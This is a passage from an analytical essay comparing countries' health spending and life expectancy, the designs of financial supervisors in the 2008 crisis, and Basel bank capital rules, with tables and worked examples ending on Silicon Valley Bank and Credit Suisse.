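| Sweden | 9.0 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Switzerland | 7.4 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 75.7 | 79.9 | 84.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5.6 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| United States | 8.8 | 13.3 | 17.2 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
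| Mean without US | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Standard deviation without US | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Standard deviation with US | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.57 |

Without the United States, spending shares moved somewhat closer together. The standard deviation fell by about a fifth, and as a percentage of the mean it fell from 17% to 9%. This is only modest evidence of convergence, because the absolute fall is small and the OECD changed its definition of health spending between the older and newer figures. With the United States included, the standard deviation rose by more than half.

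Life expectancy in the other 13 countries clearly moved in parallel, rising by nearly eight years on average while the standard deviation hardly changed. The countries again diverge when the United States is included. American life expectancy recovered to 79.0 years in 2024, but using that figure in the last column would still give a standard deviation of 1.46.

Life expectancies in Britain and Germany were within about 0.3 years of each other at all three dates, even though Germany always spent more on health. In 2024 it spent over a third more per person. Britain's tax-funded service and Germany's insurance system therefore coincided with similar life expectancies for over forty years. In 2023 the two countries had the lowest life expectancies of the 13.

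In 1980, the United States spent about the same share of GDP on health as Germany and slightly less than Denmark and Sweden, and Americans lived a little longer than Germans or Britons. The country already had private insurance, Medicare and Medicaid, so the broad design of its health system can't alone explain the later divergence. Something else must have changed, or the design must have worked badly under new conditions.

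### Pressures common to all three

All 14 countries spent a larger share of GDP on health in 2024 than in 1980. The OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025) projects that public spending on health will grow by a further 1.5% of GDP by 2045, mainly because of new technology, higher expectations and ageing populations.

As incomes rise, people who already have enough food and furniture tend to spend part of the increase on their health. Health spending rises as a share of GDP only when it grows faster than income, and new treatments make this easier by giving patients and doctors more to spend money on. A safer operation may cost less each time and still raise total spending, because surgeons can offer it to patients who were previously too frail for it. Knowledge of such treatments spreads quickly between countries, whatever their insurance arrangements.

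Ageing also adds to demand, since old people need more care, but it doesn't determine how much a country spends. Japan has the oldest population of the 14 countries and spends 10.6% of GDP, about the average for the countries other than the United States.

The remaining pressure comes from wages. Suppose 92 of every 100 workers make goods and 8 provide care, all on the same pay, so care takes 8% of spending. If goods workers begin to produce twice as much per hour, while a medical consultation takes as long as before, their wages rise and hospitals have to match them or lose staff. Care then becomes twice as expensive relative to goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol.

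The higher relative price alone does not raise health care's share of spending. If people keep buying the same amount of care and twice as many goods, care still takes 8%. But if they want care to grow in step with goods, about 15 of every 100 workers must work in health care, and its share rises to about 15%. Baumol's mechanism therefore has the greatest effect on spending when people also want more care as they get richer.

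These pressures don't depend on who runs the hospitals, so they count as shared constraints, and they fit the parallel rise in spending well. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. health spending is an outlier among advanced countries* follows each country from its earliest data to 2017. The British and German shares each grew by 0.12 percentage points a year, while the American share grew by 0.23. Because the British share started much lower, its relative growth of 1.9% a year was close to the American 2.2%.

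The design can still affect when spending rises. A government that funds health care from its own budget can hold spending down for years, as British governments did in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2000, Britain spent 7.3% of GDP on health. Public funding rose steeply from 2003, and spending jumped again during the pandemic and stayed high. By 2024, Britain's share was slightly above the average of the 13 countries. Its design seems mostly to have delayed the increase.

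### Why the United States spends more

*How Do Health Care Prices and Utilization in the United States Compare to Peer Nations?* (Tevis, McGough and colleagues, 2025) attributes high American health spending to higher prices. The United States spent $13,432 per person, against an average of $7,393 in 11 similarly wealthy countries, although Americans generally had fewer doctor visits and operations. Higher income explains little of the share of GDP that the United States spends on health, since Switzerland and Norway are at least as rich per person but spend 11.8% and 9.7%.

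Those figures give a rough estimate of the price difference. American spending per person is 1.82 times the average of the other countries. If Americans used the same amount of care, prices would have to be 82% higher to produce that gap. If they used a tenth less, prices would have to be about twice as high and would account for more than the whole gap. "Price" here includes everything that a count of visits and operations leaves out, such as paperwork, expensive equipment and costlier drugs, so it is not the same as profit or doctors' pay.

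Design probably affects spending most through these prices. In England the government can set what it pays hospitals, and in Germany the sickness funds bargain collectively under state supervision. In the United States private insurers negotiate separately, so a large hospital group has a strong bargaining position with each one.

The timing supports this explanation. In the Census Bureau's table, the German share of GDP fell from 8.7% in 1980 to 8.5% in 1990, and the Danish and Swedish shares also fell, while the American share rose from 8.8% to 11.9%. During that decade, German governments used the budgets and fee controls described above. American Medicare also began to set hospital prices, but no public authority controlled what private insurers paid. More than two-thirds of the 2024 gap between the American and German shares already existed in 1990.

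This is evidence that cost controls matter, but not that social insurance itself contains costs, since German costs soared under the same type of system in the 1970s. The gap between the American share of GDP spent on health and the other two countries' shares narrowed between 2017 and 2024. The American share was 17.2% in both years, while the British share rose from 9.7% to 11.1% and the German share from 11.3% to 12.3%. KFF's *How Does Health Spending in the U.S. Compare to Other Countries?* (2026) notes that spending has recently grown faster in comparable countries than in the United States.

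### Why Americans die younger

The survival gap opened later than the spending gap. In 1990 the United States already spent far more than Germany, but life expectancy was about 75.3 years in both countries. By 2000 Germany was about 1.5 years ahead. If a single American flaw caused both high spending and early death, the two gaps should have opened closer together, unless the flaw took a decade or more to affect health.

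Most of the gap in life expectancy between the United States and the two European countries comes from deaths before age 65. In 2014, American life expectancy at birth was about 2.3 years below Germany's and 2.5 below Britain's, according to the CDC's figures. At 65, the gaps were only 0.5 and 0.75 years. Because about 85% of Americans reach 65, deaths after that age explain roughly 0.4 years (about a fifth) of the gap with Germany and 0.6 years (about a quarter) of the gap with Britain.

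Insurance could help explain this, because nearly all Americans qualify for Medicare at 65 and many younger ones are uninsured. But overdoses, shootings and car crashes could also help explain it, since they kill mainly younger people. Americans over 65 have also lost their advantage. In 1980 they could expect to live about 1.6 years longer than Germans or Britons of the same age, but by 2000 that lead had almost disappeared. Medicare covered them throughout, so a lack of insurance in old age can't be the reason. Past smoking and obesity are more likely causes, though poor care earlier in life could also contribute.

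KFF's *What Drives Differences in Life Expectancy between the U.S. and Comparable Countries?* (2025) examined deaths in 2021 and identified chronic disease, COVID-19 and substance use disorders as the main reasons for the gap. Each depends partly on health care and partly on other factors. Better treatment of high blood pressure and better diets both prevent some deaths from heart disease. Most overdose deaths now involve illegal drugs, but American doctors helped start the opioid epidemic by prescribing painkillers too freely.

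Avoidable-death statistics have the same limitation, since they combine deaths that good care could have prevented with deaths that less smoking or safer roads could have prevented. Gunja and colleagues report 312 avoidable deaths per 100,000 people in the United States, 227 in the United Kingdom and 195 in Germany. The difference between the United Kingdom and Germany is hard to interpret because the UK figure is for 2021 and the German one is for 2020, when the pandemic was at a different stage.

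The American rate is far above the other two, so better care could plausibly save many lives. Health care could probably close well under half of the survival gap, though the available figures don't yield a reliable percentage. Americans lived as long as Germans in 1990, when the American health system had broadly the same design as it does now, and the later extension of insurance under the Affordable Care Act did not close the gap. American life expectancy also rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, which is too fast for a change in institutions to explain.

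### Access and protection from costs

The designs differ more clearly in whether patients can afford the care they need. Gunja and colleagues report that Americans were more likely to skip care because of its cost than people in any other country they compared. American households paid $462 per person out of pocket for medicines and similar goods, compared with $173 in Britain and $171 in Germany. Britain and Germany again look alike even though they raise money differently, probably because both cover nearly everyone and limit what patients pay.

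The Commonwealth Fund's *New International Report* (2026) attributes poor American results to incomplete coverage, weak primary care, high costs to patients and disparities in access. The evidence is less convincing for primary care than for costs. The United States has 0.3 general practitioners per 1,000 people, against 0.8 in Britain and 1.1 in Germany. But Sweden has fewer than Britain, at 0.6, and Swedes live over two years longer.

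Anandaciva found that British patients are well protected from catastrophic medical bills, though less so for dental care. Delays are a more common problem. Waits for hip, knee and cataract operations were about average among comparable countries in 2019, but the number of these operations fell much more sharply in Britain than elsewhere in the first year of the pandemic. Britain also has far fewer hospital beds, scanners, doctors and nurses than many of those countries. Spending more on staff and equipment might therefore shorten waits without changing who pays for care.

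Waiting lists and high charges both limit how much care people use, but they affect patients differently. A waiting list delays treatment for everyone who can't afford to go private, while high charges may keep poor or badly insured patients from getting treatment at all.

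## Financial supervisors and the 2008 crisis

Financial supervisors check whether banks, insurers and securities firms follow the rules, and can punish or close those that don't. In *The Evolution of Financial Supervision*, Masciandaro and Quintyn (2013) trace the modern form of this work to the 1970s, when rich countries began to lift their tight controls on lending and interest rates. Banks could then compete and take risks more freely, so someone had to supervise them. Governments organised supervision in different ways, and the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested all the designs at about the same time.

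### Three designs

Under *sectoral* supervision, banks, insurers and securities firms each have their own supervisor. Under *integrated* supervision, one supervisor oversees all three. Under *twin peaks*, one authority checks the soundness of every kind of firm, for example whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses. A second authority checks the firms' conduct, for example whether a bank sells its customers suitable products.

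If a group owns a bank and an insurer that have both invested heavily in property, two sectoral supervisors may each see an acceptable risk and miss the combined one. An integrated supervisor can see the whole group, but if it misjudges the risk, there is no second supervisor to notice. It may also tolerate sales of poor insurance policies because the profits make the group safer. The twin peaks model gives a separate authority the job of protecting customers, but the two authorities then have to share information.

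Any of these supervisors can be part of the central bank or separate from it. *Who Should Supervise?* (Eichengreen and Dincer, 2011) sets out the arguments for each arrangement. A central bank that supervises badly may be tempted to keep interest rates low to cover up the damage. But the central bank is also the lender of last resort, so it needs to know which banks are sound before it lends to them in an emergency. In the late 1990s Britain moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new integrated supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). In 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock suffered the first British bank run in more than a century, and many people blamed poor coordination between the FSA and the Bank of England.

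### Countries with the same design

The verdicts in the table come from *Financial regulators' global variety show* (2013), in which Howard Davies, the FSA's first chairman and a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared countries' records. Details of the Singaporean and Canadian designs come from a list of supervisors in Masciandaro and Romelli (2017), *Central bankers as supervisors*.

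| Country | Design during the crisis | Did the central bank supervise banks? | Davies's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Twin peaks | Yes | Very poor |
| Australia | Twin peaks | No | Success |
| Britain | Integrated | No | Failure |
| Singapore | Integrated | Yes | Avoided most of the trouble |
| United States | Many supervisors, divided by sector and activity | Yes, with other agencies | Failure |
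| Canada | One supervisor for banks and insurers, others for securities | No | Success |

Davies concluded that it was hard to find any correlation between the structure of supervision and success in preventing or handling the crisis. The central bank's role doesn't explain the results either. Among the twin peaks countries, the one with supervision inside the central bank did worse, but among the countries with an integrated supervisor, the one with that arrangement did better.

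Britain and the United States designed financial supervision very differently, but both divided responsibility in ways that mattered in the 2008 crisis. The American insurer AIG answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose main job was to oversee savings banks, and to New York State's insurance department. Davies called this arrangement wholly inadequate. Britain had put all its financial firms under one supervisor, but this created a new division between the supervisor and the central bank, which had the money to lend in a crisis.

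Davies had a personal stake in the question, since if structure doesn't matter, the design of the agency he led was not to blame. However, he admitted that the British system had done no better than the American one. A more serious problem is that a few pairs of countries can't show that design has no effect. Suppose one design halves the chance of a banking crisis from 40% to 20%. If crises were independent, two countries with the better design would still fare differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and two with the worse design would do so 48% of the time. With dozens of countries to choose from, it would be easy to find pairs like those in the table even if design mattered a great deal.

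The pairs show that no design guaranteed success or failure, but they don't account for luck or exposure. Some countries' banks may have bought fewer American mortgage securities regardless of who supervised them.

### Larger samples

Statistical studies cover many more countries, but their findings conflict. They also compare average performance under different designs, which doesn't show whether countries' results became more alike.

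Eichengreen and Dincer report the clearest advantage for one arrangement, supervision by an independent agency. They classified the main bank supervisor in up to 140 countries from 1998 to 2010 as the central bank, an independent agency or an agency that depended on the government. To count as independent, an agency needed its own secure budget and could not be part of another body. In the data they used for matching, bad loans (those not being repaid on time) averaged 3.4% of GDP under independent agencies and 8.9% elsewhere.

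Much of this gap existed because independent agencies were more common in rich countries with accountable governments. When Eichengreen and Dincer compared each observation from a country with an independent agency to the most similar one from a country without, the gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5. When they instead used a weighted average of many similar observations, it fell to 2.4. Both smaller gaps were statistically significant. But only 91 observations came from countries with an independent agency. Each covers one country in one year, so the same few countries appear repeatedly, and the result is probably less certain than it looks.

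They also tried to isolate the supervisor's effect by using legal tradition, the rule of law and the quality of government to predict which type of supervisor a country would have, then testing whether the predicted type was associated with bad loans. This method works only if those predictors affect bad loans solely through the choice of supervisor, which is unlikely, because good courts help banks recover their money whoever supervises them. The estimated reduction in the bad-loan rate is about 12 percentage points, more than the 8.9% average in countries without an independent agency, so it can't be the typical effect.

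Eichengreen and Dincer found that no type of supervisor had a significant effect on banking crises over the full period. When they left out 2007 to 2010, which included the largest crisis of the period, countries with independent agencies had fewer crises, but the result was significant only at the 10% level and depended on the method.

Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, examined whether supervision had made the economies of 102 countries more resilient in 2008 and 2009. Countries that concentrated supervision in fewer agencies were less resilient, as were those whose supervisors had better governance, which includes independence and accountability. The central bank's share of supervision made no significant difference. Before the crisis, most experts had expected concentrated supervision and good governance to help.

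Countries with large, open financial sectors were more exposed to the 2008 crisis, and many of them had also adopted the recommended kind of supervisor. Their exposure could explain the whole correlation between accountable supervisors and lower resilience, so it would be a mistake to conclude that such supervisors cause recessions. The analysis that found this correlation also linked lower resilience to better public regulation and to freer financial markets, as Todesco explains in *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*. Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin (2011) also found that countries whose policies favoured liberal credit markets had weaker output growth in 2008 and 2009.

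*The Effectiveness of Financial Supervision Frameworks* (Sohn and Vyshnevskyi, 2020) compared designs directly, using 49 members of the G20 or OECD from 1997 to 2015. It measured success by the *Z-score* of each country's banks, which is the sum of capital and profit, both as a percentage of assets, divided by the standard deviation of profit. If capital is 8%, profit 1% and the standard deviation 0.8%, the score is 9/0.8, or about 11, close to the sample average. Profit would then have to fall about 11 standard deviations below its average to wipe out the capital.

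The table gives their estimates relative to sectoral supervision, with intervals calculated from the standard errors. A functional design assigns supervisors to activities, such as taking deposits, instead of to types of firm. A hybrid combines features of the other designs.

| Design | Difference in Z-score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.92 | −0.07 to 1.90 |
| Functional | 0.87 | −0.90 to 2.63 |
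| Twin peaks | 0.73 | −1.25 to 2.70 |
| Integrated | 0.57 | −0.31 to 1.44 |

Sohn and Vyshnevskyi report that hybrids did better than sectoral supervision at the 10% significance level. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the result is significant at that level only if we rule out in advance that hybrids could be worse. "Hybrid" is also hardly a design that a government could copy, since the category includes 18 of the 49 countries, among them both the United States and Canada.

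The intervals are too wide to establish that the designs perform equally well. The estimates also hold banks' profits and regulatory capital constant, although both are closely related to the components of the Z-score. Supervisors protect banks largely by requiring them to hold more capital, so this comparison leaves out much of what a better design could achieve.

### Why the results differ

These studies often test different things. Eichengreen and Dincer asked who supervises banks, while Sohn and Vyshnevskyi asked how governments divide supervision across the whole financial sector. Studies can also classify the same country differently. Sohn and Vyshnevskyi classify Germany as integrated, but a summary of research by Fraccaroli on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2020) gives it as an example of supervision shared between a central bank and an agency. Sohn and Vyshnevskyi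 list South Korea as a hybrid, while Masciandaro and Romelli list it as having a single supervisor.

The measures of success also differ. Bad loans are a poor warning of a crisis, because during a boom even weak borrowers can often repay by taking out another loan. A country could have few bad loans in 2006 and a collapsing banking system two years later. The Z-score has a similar weakness, because a few calm years reduce the variation in profits and raise the score. Economic growth during the crisis depends on exports, government spending and much else that bank supervisors don't control. The number of bank failures is also ambiguous, because a good supervisor may let a badly run bank fail if this doesn't endanger other banks. Masciandaro and Quintyn argue that financial soundness is hard to define and can't be strictly measured.

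Studies that use the same measure can still reach different results. *Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision*, by Barth, Dopico and colleagues, covered 70 countries and found more bad loans where central banks supervised banks. *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* (Fraccaroli, 2019) covered 116 countries from 1970 to 2016 and found no significant effect of supervisory governance. In a later summary, Fraccaroli argues that the effect depends on the country. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) found no link between supervision by central banks and greater financial instability. It appeared in a series published by the European Central Bank (ECB), which is both a central bank and a supervisor.

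Reverse causation may be the hardest problem, because banking crises also lead governments to replace supervisors. Suppose that the supervisor has no effect on bad loans, which stay at 3% for three years, jump to 12% in a crisis, and then fall to 9%, 6% and 3% as banks write them off. The government replaces the supervisor just after the peak. Bad loans average 5.25% under the old supervisor and 6% under the new one, so the new design looks worse. A study that started in the crisis year would instead show bad loans falling from 12% to 3%, which would make the new design look effective.

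Governments do change how supervision is organised after failures. Britain took supervision away from the Bank of England after the collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, and gave it back after the Financial Services Authority's failures in the financial crisis. Comparing many countries doesn't remove the bias this creates if crises generally push governments towards whichever design is popular at the time.

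### Copying or a common shock

Financial supervision has followed fashions. Gandrud (2013), in *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas*, tracked 83 countries and other jurisdictions up to 2007. In the late 1980s, central banks and finance ministries did most of the supervising. During the early 1990s, many countries added a specialised agency, usually for securities, as the United States had long done with its Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By 1996, nearly 40% of the sample had this "SEC model". From 1997, more countries adopted a single supervisor outside the central bank, like Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), and 19 of the reforms in the sample created one.

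Some governments openly followed others. Taiwan's single supervisor listed "Global Trend" among the main reasons for its creation, and a former official of China's central bank described the FSA as the leader of "international fashion". But governments can also make similar reforms at about the same time because of a common shock, such as a worldwide crisis or the growth of firms that combine banking and insurance. Gandrud tried to separate these explanations in one way, and Masciandaro and Romelli in another.

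Gandrud asked whether the effects of crises and of other countries' choices changed once experts began to promote a model. If governments choose integrated supervision after a crisis because it solves their problem, crises should have the same effect in every period. If crises instead make worried governments adopt whatever experts currently recommend, the effect should appear only after the promotion starts. The British government, the International Monetary Fund and others began promoting the FSA model in 1997. Gandrud found that after this, crises and the choices of some groups of peer countries encouraged its adoption. Crises had no clear effect on adoption of the SEC model, which had fewer promoters.

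This is some evidence for imitation, but the test is limited because hardly any country adopted the FSA model for any reason before 1997. The Asian financial crisis also began that year, so the shock coincided with the promotion of the model.

Masciandaro and Romelli scored how much of the financial sector the central bank supervised in each of 105 countries from 1996 to 2013. A banking crisis in the previous two years roughly doubled or tripled the chance that a country would change the central bank's role in a given year. Countries were also more likely to change it when more countries worldwide, or on the same continent, were doing so.

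The estimated effect of reforms around the world disappeared once the model included *year fixed effects*, which allow for common shocks by removing anything that affects all countries equally in a given year. But the worldwide share of reforming countries is practically the same for every country in a given year, so the fixed effects also remove nearly all its variation, and its standard error became about eight times as large. The test therefore can't rule out worldwide imitation or distinguish it from a worldwide shock.

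The effect of reforms on the same continent hardly changed. Each one-point rise in the percentage of a continent's countries that had reformed was associated with an increase of about 8% in a country's own chance of reform, so a 5% chance would become about 5.4%. A worldwide shock can't easily explain this, but a regional one could, since the euro crisis and new European laws affected many neighbouring countries at once. If a country's own reform counts towards its continent's share, part of the relationship is automatic.

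A test with a time lag avoids this last problem. Masciandaro and Romelli found that central banks in 65 countries tended to gain powers the year after those in nearby countries did, while changes in nearby countries in the same year had no significant effect. We would expect this delay from imitation, because copying takes time. The model also adjusts for recent banking crises in each country, which matters because a crisis that spreads slowly across a region could produce the same delay.

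They also found that countries whose arrangements differed more from those of their neighbours or main trading partners were more likely to reform. This test counts reforms in any direction, even away from a country's peers, so it is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

Crises and imitation probably act together to change how countries organize supervision. After the Asian crisis, Japan and South Korea created supervisors outside the central bank. After 2007 the direction reversed, and 15 of the 19 reforms in Masciandaro and Romelli's data gave central banks a larger role. If crises revealed which design worked best, governments would have had little reason to move in opposite directions. They may have copied what other governments were doing at the time, or just punished whoever was in charge when the banks failed. Either would change institutions without necessarily improving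 them. In 2013, for example, Britain adopted twin peaks with the soundness authority inside the central bank, the Dutch arrangement that Davies had judged a very poor performer.

### The designs since the crisis

Imitation has not made countries' designs uniform. Masciandaro and Quintyn (2009), in *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks*, described arrangements as more diverse than ever before after the previous decade's reforms. This is compatible with widespread copying, because variety increases when most countries start with similar arrangements and a minority copy a new model. It falls again only if most of the others follow.

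Calvo, Crisanto and colleagues (2018), in *Financial supervisory architecture*, surveyed 82 jurisdictions and found that only about 15% had changed the basic design of their financial supervision since the 2008 crisis. Most of these had moved from sectoral towards more integrated supervision, but sectoral supervision was still the most common design. Nearly a third of the 19 jurisdictions hit by the crisis had changed their design, which implies that only about a tenth of the others had. Sectoral supervision was less common in rich countries. In Sohn and Vyshnevskyi's list for 2015, 20 of the 49 countries had integrated supervision, 18 had hybrids, seven had sectoral supervision and four had twin peaks.

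Countries have become more alike in some of the tasks they assign to financial authorities. Calvo and colleagues found that 86% of jurisdictions had made an authority, usually the central bank, responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole. Central banks were also the main bank supervisors in about two-thirds of jurisdictions. Governments thus responded to the crisis by adding similar new functions, mostly to the designs they already had.

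The largest change in the euro area has been the shift of some supervision from national to EU level. Since 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the most important banks, while national authorities have kept day-to-day responsibility for smaller ones. In 2026 the ECB argued that more cooperation between national supervisors would help, but that consistent enforcement of EU rules required supervision at EU level. The ECB is not neutral on this question, because it could gain powers from such a change. Davies suggested that the content of financial rules may matter more than the structure of the bodies that enforce them. Much of that content, including the Basel rules on bank capital, was already common to many countries.

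## Banks under the common Basel capital rules

In the earlier cases, the question was whether countries with different institutional designs had similar outcomes. Bank capital lets us test whether similar rules produce similar outcomes, because governments set out to make the rules alike. Since 1988, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, has agreed common standards for how much capital banks need. If these standards produce similar outcomes, banks with the same loans should have about the same protection against losses.

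The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, according to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so its standards are a weak kind of harmonisation. Each country has to write them into its own rules and can change them in the process.

### How the capital ratio works

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money. If a bank has lent $1,000 million and has $60 million of capital, it can lose $60 million before it owes more than it owns. The Basel rules compare capital with *risk-weighted assets*, which a bank calculates by multiplying each asset by a percentage that is higher for riskier assets, then adding the results. Basel I, the 1988 accord, fixed these risk weights and required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. Basel II (2004) let large banks calculate many of the weights with their own models, if their supervisor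 agreed. Basel III, first published in 2010, requires more and better capital. It also adds a minimum *leverage ratio*, which compares capital with total exposures without risk weights.

Suppose two banks have made identical loans to the same borrowers and each has $60 million of capital. Bank A uses standard weights and Bank B uses its own models.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million of company loans | Weight 100%, counts as $600 million | Weight 60%, counts as $360 million |
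| $400 million of home loans | Weight 35%, counts as $140 million | Weight 15%, counts as $60 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | $740 million | $420 million |
| Capital ratio | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| Capital as a share of all loans | 6% | 6% |

If both banks lose $50 million on their loans, each has $10 million left, even though Bank B looks much safer. Bank B could also meet the 8% minimum with only $34 million of capital, while Bank A would need $59 million, so the same rule can leave the two banks with very different protection.

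### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes two tests of how far real banks disagree in this way. The first used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks, whose average risk weights varied considerably. Most of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned, which is how the rules are meant to work. A bank that lends mainly to safe governments should have a lower average weight than one that lends to small firms.

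For the second comparison, 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies, so differences in what they owned couldn't explain the results. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely each borrower was to default and how much of the loan they would lose if it did. For some outliers, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

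A difference of two points either way matters. With $100 million of capital, a ratio of 12% implies risk-weighted assets of $833 million, while a ratio of 8% implies $1,250 million, one and a half times as much. Models can differ this much without being extreme. In the Basel formula, a loan's weight is proportional to the share of it that the bank expects to lose in a default, so a bank that expects to lose 45% gives the loan a weight one and a half times that given by a bank that expects to lose 30%.

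The banks agreed most closely about companies and least about governments. One likely reason they disagreed is that these borrowers rarely default, which leaves banks with little data. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 large companies for ten years, and each company's true chance of default is 0.1% a year. The bank should expect two defaults, but anything from none to four would be unsurprising, so its estimate of the annual risk could reasonably be anywhere from zero to 0.2%.

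Banks also have a motive to choose low estimates, which let them operate with less capital. The outliers lay on both sides of the benchmark, so this motive can't be the whole explanation. But the exercise compared banks with one another rather than with later defaults, so it could not have shown whether all 32 were too optimistic by the same amount.

### Limits on banks' own models

The Committee finished Basel III in December 2017, apart from some rules on trading that followed in 2019. The final standards restrict the use of models directly. Banks may no longer model their operational risk (losses from things like fraud and computer failures) or use their own estimates of losses in default for loans to large companies and other banks. The Committee also set minimum values for some inputs to the remaining models.

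The best-known change is the *output floor*. A bank that uses models must still calculate its risk-weighted assets under the standard weights, and the total it uses for its capital ratio may not be less than 72.5% of that figure. In the example above, the floor for Bank B is 72.5% of $740 million, or about $537 million. Its capital ratio falls from 14.3% to 11.2%, which halves the gap with Bank A. Models can no longer raise any bank's ratio to more than about 1.38 times (1/0.725) what it would be under the standard weights.

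The floor affects only banks with low weights, so it does nothing about a bank whose models are unusually cautious. It also applies to the total, so a bank can still give one kind of loan a very low weight if its other weights are high enough. The floor makes ratios easier to compare but less informative about risk. If Bank B's models are right and its borrowers are safer than the standard weights imply, the floor removes part of its reward for lending to them.

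It is too early to know how much the floor has narrowed the spread among real banks, because the EU is raising the floor in steps and will not reach 72.5% until 2030. The level for 2026 is 55%, or $407 million in the example. Bank B's $420 million is already above that, so the floor would not yet change its ratio.

### National rules since 1999

Capital is only one part of bank regulation, and the World Bank's surveys show how the other parts have changed. *Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2013) describes the first four rounds. Officials in each country answered hundreds of questions about their rules, and the paper combines the answers into indices. The capital index, for example, runs from 0 to 10 and is higher if a country follows the Basel I risk weights or makes banks deduct unrealised losses on securities from their capital.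 The table counts the countries that moved in each direction between 1999 and 2011.

| Area of regulation | Stricter | Looser | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 65 | 28 | 14 |
| External governance (audits, disclosure and credit ratings) | 37 | 3 | 2 |
| Limits on banks' other business | 43 | 36 | 18 |

Countries mostly changed their rules on capital and external governance in the same direction. Some strengthened and others weakened their limits on banks' other activities, their rules that help private investors monitor banks, and the powers of their supervisors. Slightly more countries weakened supervisors' powers than strengthened them.

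These counts show which way countries moved but not how much they differed, so they can't establish convergence on their own. Barth and colleagues conclude that countries converged somewhat in some areas but that "substantial heterogeneity" remained. Countries differed, for example, on what a bank may do. In 2011 Switzerland and Hong Kong let banks deal freely in securities, insurance and property, while Uganda and Guyana prohibited all three. The number of countries barring banks from insurance fell from 40 to 19 between the first and fourth surveys, but the number barring them from owning non-financial firms rose from 8 to 38.

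The financial crisis also had mixed effects. Between the third survey, which describes rules in 2006, and the fourth, 79% of countries tightened their capital rules. But 45% reduced their supervisors' powers, which is hard to explain if every country drew the same lesson from the crisis.

*Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* (Anginer, Bertay and colleagues, 2019) reports on the fifth round, which covers 160 jurisdictions from 2011 to 2016. In the OECD's high-income members, banks' average capital rose from 14.6% of risk-weighted assets in 2010 to 18.7% in 2016. Developing countries started with higher ratios and showed no significant change. By 2016 the rich countries had overtaken most developing regions instead of converging with them.

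Part of the rise in the risk-weighted capital ratio in rich countries came from a fall in risk-weighted assets relative to total assets, especially at large banks. Capital as a share of total assets therefore improved less. A fall in risk-weighted assets from 50% to 39% of total assets would raise the risk-weighted capital ratio from 14.6% to 18.7% with no new capital. Banks can produce such a fall by switching to safer assets or by finding lower risk weights for the same ones. In countries that had been through a crisis, ratios based on risk weights rose, but the simple leverage ratio showed no statistically significant improvement.

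The numerator changed too, because by the fifth survey more countries let banks count subordinated debt, hybrid debt and gains from revaluing assets towards *tier 1 capital*, the category that is supposed to absorb losses best. Using data on more than 20,000 banks, Anginer and colleagues found that the capital ratio was more closely related to a bank's risk in countries with a strict definition of high-quality capital. A ratio of 12% is therefore better evidence of safety in some Basel III countries than in others.

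They also found that countries were more likely to adopt Basel III, and two of its extra capital buffers, if others in the same region had done so. As with reforms of supervision, this could reflect either imitation or shared regional pressures. If it was imitation, that may help explain why formal adoption has spread further than consistent definitions of capital, since adopting a standard in name is easier than giving up the exceptions that domestic banks rely on.

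### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

In March 2023 two banks failed nine days apart, under quite different versions of the Basel rules.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Reduced US requirements for banks of its size | Basel III, plus extra Swiss requirements for the largest banks |
| Common equity (the best capital) at the end of 2022, as a share of risk-weighted assets | About 12% | About 14% |
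| Main weakness | Losses on bonds; large uninsured deposits | Years of scandals and trading losses; clients' distrust |
| Withdrawals | $42 billion in one day | More than 110 billion Swiss francs in late 2022, then another run in March |
| End | Regulators closed it on 10 March | UBS agreed to buy it on 19 March, in a deal that the Swiss government arranged |

Basel III requires common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5% that banks can use in bad times. Both banks reported far more than that.

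Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from American technology firms and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. By then, a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's "tailoring" of its rules had reduced the requirements for banks of this size. The bank put much of the new money into long-term, government-backed bonds. Such bonds have low or zero risk weights because the borrower is almost certain to pay, but they lose value when interest rates rise. If new bonds pay 4%, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% is worth about 80% of its face value. The Basel standards set no common minimum capital requirement for this risk and leave most of it to supervisors' judgement.

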